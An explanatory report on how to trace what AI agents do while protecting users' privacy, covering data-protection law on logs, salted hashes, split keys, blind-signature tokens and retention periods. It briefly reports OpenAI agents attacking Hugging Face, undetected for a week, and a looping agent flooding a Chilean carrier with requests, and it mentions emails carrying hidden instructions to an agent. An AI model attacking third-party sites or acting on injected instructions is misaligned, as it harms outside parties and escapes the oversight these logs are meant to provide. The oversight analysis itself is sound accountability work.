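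The case for tracing is strongest where victims can't see the pattern. A romance-scam agent may be talking to hundreds of people, each of whom sees only their own conversation. In a 2024 paper on visibility, Chan and colleagues compare tracing to familiar kinds of oversight, such as employers supervising staff and shareholders auditing managers. They accept that these measures can be expensive and intrusive but consider them necessary for governing agents.

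The comparison works well for the freight company but less well for private individuals. Someone who asks an agent about a symptom hasn't accepted a position of responsibility, as a manager has. Journalists and dissidents have more to lose. If a newspaper's agent downloads a ministry's contracts under the newspaper's name, the ministry learns about the investigation before publication. A dissident identified in the same way could go to prison. The records can do harm even if nobody misuses them, because people who expect to be identified may not ask.

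Much of the disagreement is about whether names can stay hidden until there is evidence of harm, and whether the people able to reveal them can resist pressure. No technical design can guarantee that they will, so it makes sense to require less identification when an agent can do less damage. An agent that reads public pages shouldn't need a name, but one that moves money or writes to strangers should be traceable to somebody. The flood of requests in Chile complicates this rule because that agent was mostly reading pages, but a site can limit requests without knowing who sends them.

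### What data protection law asks of logs

European and British law require personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose, and require organisations to be able to account for how they use it. The ICO connects accountability to being able to trace personal information through an agent's work, but also says organisations should not give agents access to information just because it might be useful later. A complete log helps an organisation account for its use of personal data, but keeping everything in case of an incident can easily breach the requirement to hold only what is necessary.

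The AEPD treats logs as both a safeguard and a risk, depending on how an organisation uses them. In Diego's case, if the agent mentioned his surgery to another customer, the log may be the only way to find out who was told. But the log also lets any administrator with access to it read about his surgery.

The AEPD also says designers must plan for people's rights over this data, including access, correction and erasure. Erasure has legal exceptions. Where it applies, it conflicts with tamper-evident logs, because deleting Diego's email from a hash chain makes the chain fail its check. The company can avoid this by storing the email separately and putting only its hash in the chain. It can correct the guess about January by adding a new record that refers to the old one.

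Logs must also be used only for their original purpose. Records that Ana's employer keeps for security should not end up in her performance review. Companies may also be tempted to train models on the data they collect. The Data Protection Commission reports that several had planned to do so with private messages obtained through agents and similar tools, and that they have now promised not to. A law that requires logs, as the EU's AI Act will for high-risk systems, justifies keeping records of the events it covers, but hardly a copy of every email the agent opened.

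British regulators have not yet settled the details. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the January report from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is not formal guidance. In October the ICO asked companies for evidence on 30 points, including tamper-evident logs that record an agent's identity with its actions and audit trails that show whose data it used. The call closed on November 20, and the answers will inform guidance and a statutory code, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*.

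Existing law applies in the meantime. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO has contacted OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests and deployments of agents. It quotes an ICO director saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

### Storing hashes instead of content

The freight company could replace Diego's email in the log with a hash. If somebody later suspects that the email contained hidden instructions, an engineer can hash the original in Ana's mailbox and confirm that the agent read exactly that text.

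Hashing does not protect short or predictable content. A Chilean mobile number has eight digits after a fixed prefix, so there are only 100 million possibilities. A modern graphics processor can hash them all in under a second and find the one that matches. Names are even easier to guess from a list.

The usual defence is to add a salt, a long random number that is different for every record:

stored value = H(salt, content)

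Anyone trying to guess the content now needs the salt, which the company should store separately. The salt also stops an outsider from noticing that two records contain the same phone number. If the company deletes both the content and the salt, the stored value keeps its place in the chain, but even an investigator can learn practically nothing from it.

Hashing doesn't hide the rest of the record. An observer could still see that Ana's agent searched her mailbox at 22:47 on a Sunday and then wrote to a Chilean company.

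### Splitting the power to unmask

The company can encrypt Ana's name instead of deleting it, and divide the key among several parties so that no single party can read the name. In Shamir's secret sharing, a common method, the key is the starting point of a straight line and each party holds one other point on it.

Take a key of 42 and a randomly chosen slope of 17:

share = 42 + 17 × (number of the party)

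The company (party 1) gets 59, an outside custodian (party 2) gets 76, and an independent ombudsman (party 3) gets 93. Any two of them can work out the line by combining their shares. For example, the company's and the ombudsman's shares differ by 34 over two steps, so the slope is 17 and the key is 59 − 17 = 42. One share alone fits every possible key equally well, provided the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a prime number, such as 97 in this example. Real keys have about 77 digits.

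Any two shares are enough to recover the name, so it remains recoverable if one party loses its share or refuses to help. But two parties can also collude, or a government can compel both. Placing the parties in different countries makes this harder but also slows urgent investigations. Each task needs its own key, since otherwise unmasking Ana once would unmask everyone in the log. Splitting the key doesn't protect her name where it appears elsewhere, such as in her prompt or the vendor's account records.

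### Anonymous credentials

An anonymous credential lets an agent prove that an issuer has checked its user without revealing who the user is. One simple kind is a token with a blind signature, which the issuer makes without seeing what it signs. Privacy Pass, a system the IETF published in 2024, can work this way.

In this toy example, every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The issuer's public number is 3 and its private number is 7.

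1. Ana's agent picks a random token, 17, and a random disguise, 2. It calculates 17 × 2³ = 136, which leaves 4, and sends the 4 to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks Ana's account and her daily allowance. It signs by calculating 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16.
3. The agent removes the disguise: 16 ÷ 2 = 8. This is the signature on the token.
4. The agent gives the carrier 17 and 8. The carrier calculates 8³ = 512, which leaves 17, so the signature is valid.

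The issuer saw only 4 and 16, and the carrier sees only 17 and 8. Even if they share these numbers, they can't tell which token was Ana's, because for every token there is a disguise that would connect it to what the issuer saw. Real systems use numbers of more than 600 digits and hash the token first.

If the issuer gives each person 500 tokens a day and sites reject used ones, a looping agent can make only 500 requests that day. This would have protected the carrier in Chile without identifying anyone. But an investigator learns almost nothing from the tokens, so they suit low-risk reading better than payments or messages. For riskier actions, an agent could also attach its user's name, encrypted with a key split among several holders, and a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer checked that name. The user then stays anonymous unless the holders agree to decrypt the name.

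People can sell, lend or steal tokens. A token hides its holder only among people who use the same issuer, so if a company is the issuer's only customer, the token effectively reveals the company. Checking identities at the start excludes people who lack documents or fear whoever checks them.

Tokens hide the user from websites, but the model vendor still has the prompts and the account. A journalist who wants to hide from the vendor too can run a downloaded model on a private computer. A criminal can do the same, and in both cases investigators have no vendor log to check.

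### Short retention

Deleting records early is the simplest remedy and protects against later theft and policy changes. The law firm Pearl Cohen lists strict retention periods among the measures in the Spanish guidance, along with replacing names with pseudonyms and keeping the memories of different tasks separate.

Early deletion can also destroy evidence before anyone knows it matters. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. If it had deleted transcripts after seven days, almost all the evidence would have been gone. A vendor can reduce this risk by preserving only the sessions relevant to a complaint, but this works only if somebody complains before those sessions are deleted and describes them well enough for the vendor to find them.

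The company can also set different retention periods for different fields. For run-34, it could delete the prompt, email text and contact list after 30 days. It could keep the instance's identifier, times, tools used and salted hashes for six months, with Ana's name encrypted under a split key. If Marta complained in February about a strange message, an engineer could still find the run and, with a second party's consent, confirm that Ana had launched it. If the original emails were still in Ana's mailbox, the engineer could also check which ones the agent had read. But nobody could recover the exact prompt from the log, so Ana might be unable to prove she never asked the agent to send that message.
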